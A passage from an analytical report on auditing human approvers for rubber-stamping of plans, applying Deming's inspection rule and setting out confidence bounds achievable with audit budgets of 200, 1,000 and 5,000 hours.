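Their inspector learns the defect rate from the same inspections that remove defects. A second reader would estimate the rubber-stamping rate badly this way, because most plans they see are sound, and a sound plan does not show whether the first approver understood it. The organisation needs deep audits to learn that rate, and can then use Deming's rule to decide whether to use a second reader.

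Deming's rule also requires the rate to be stable. He held that a manufacturer cannot rationally predict quality or cost unless its process is in "statistical control", meaning that it varies only at random around a steady level. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, notes that the rule assumes the process is monitored continuously with control charts and that no batches come from periods when it was out of control. SPC for Excel likewise cautions that even when the rule calls for "no inspection", a company still has to inspect enough items to know that its supplier's process is stable.

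The loss from a missed defect is often as uncertain as the rate. Baudin calls the rule logically unimpeachable but says this loss is mainly damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. In the running example, if a bad plan wasted 1,000 hours instead of 2,000, the dividing line would move from 5% to 10%. Management should therefore calculate the dividing line for a range of losses before seeking a very precise estimate of the rate. According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, Deming accepted that inspecting everything may be necessary in extreme cases, such as when safety is at risk. Plans that could do irreversible damage probably belong in this category, whatever the audits find.

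Deming complained more broadly that acceptance sampling "does not build quality that is not already there". He estimated from experience that about 85% of the causes of variation and high cost lay in the system that managers had created, and 15% in particular workers or machines. If the same is true of approvals, shorter plans and lighter workloads will achieve more than any number of audits.

### What three budgets can show

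The table below applies the methods of the earlier sections to three budgets, at 20 hours per audit. Its second column assumes that every verdict is correct and that approvals are independent. The third allows for moderate problems. Verdicts on one person's approvals have a correlation of 0.3, and auditors catch 80% of rubber stamps but wrongly fail 5% of understood approvals. Auditors spread their work evenly over the 20 approvers and give every failure an independent second audit. The second audits lower the share of examined rubber stamps that are confirmed to 64% and raise the average time per selected approval to about 21 hours.

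All bounds are at 95% confidence. Unless a cell says otherwise, they describe how approvers like these tend to behave, including in future quarters.

| Budget | What ideal audits can show | What audits can show with clustering and errors | What they cannot show in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 10 audits: a rate below 26% if all pass, or above 5% if three fail | 9 audits: a rate below 44% if no failure is confirmed, or above 5% if three are | that the rate is below 5% |
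| 1,000 hours | 50 audits: a rate below 5.8% if all pass | 47 audits: a rate below 14% if no failure is confirmed (below 10% for this quarter's approvals alone) | that the rate is below 5%, or that training has cut it from 20% to 10% |
| 5,000 hours | 250 audits: a rate below 1.2% if all pass, or below 5% with up to six failures | 238 audits: a rate below 8.2% if no failure is confirmed (below about 2% for this quarter's approvals alone) | that the rate is below 1%, or that any one approver's rate is below 5% |

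At the pilot's 45 hours per audit, the same budgets would cover only 4, 22 and 110 audits. The bounds under ideal assumptions would be 53%, 12.7% and 2.7%.

Even the smallest budget can expose a serious problem. If a quarter of approvals were rubber stamps, ten accurate audits would include at least one failure about 94% of the time. Under ideal assumptions, 1,000 hours is almost enough to show that the rate is no higher than the 5% the organisation can tolerate, but under the more realistic assumptions it is far from enough.

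Clean results also become less likely as the number of audits grows. Even with second audits, an organisation with no rubber stamps would have about a 45% chance of at least one wrongly confirmed failure in 238 audits. An organisation that spends 5,000 hours should therefore plan to allow a few failures.

By the design-effect approximation, even an unlimited number of audits of these 20 approvers would provide only as much evidence about how such people behave in general as about 67 independent audits, and the bound would stay near 7%. To show that the rate is below 5% beyond the current quarter, the organisation would have to audit more people, for example in other departments that use the same planner and written standard.
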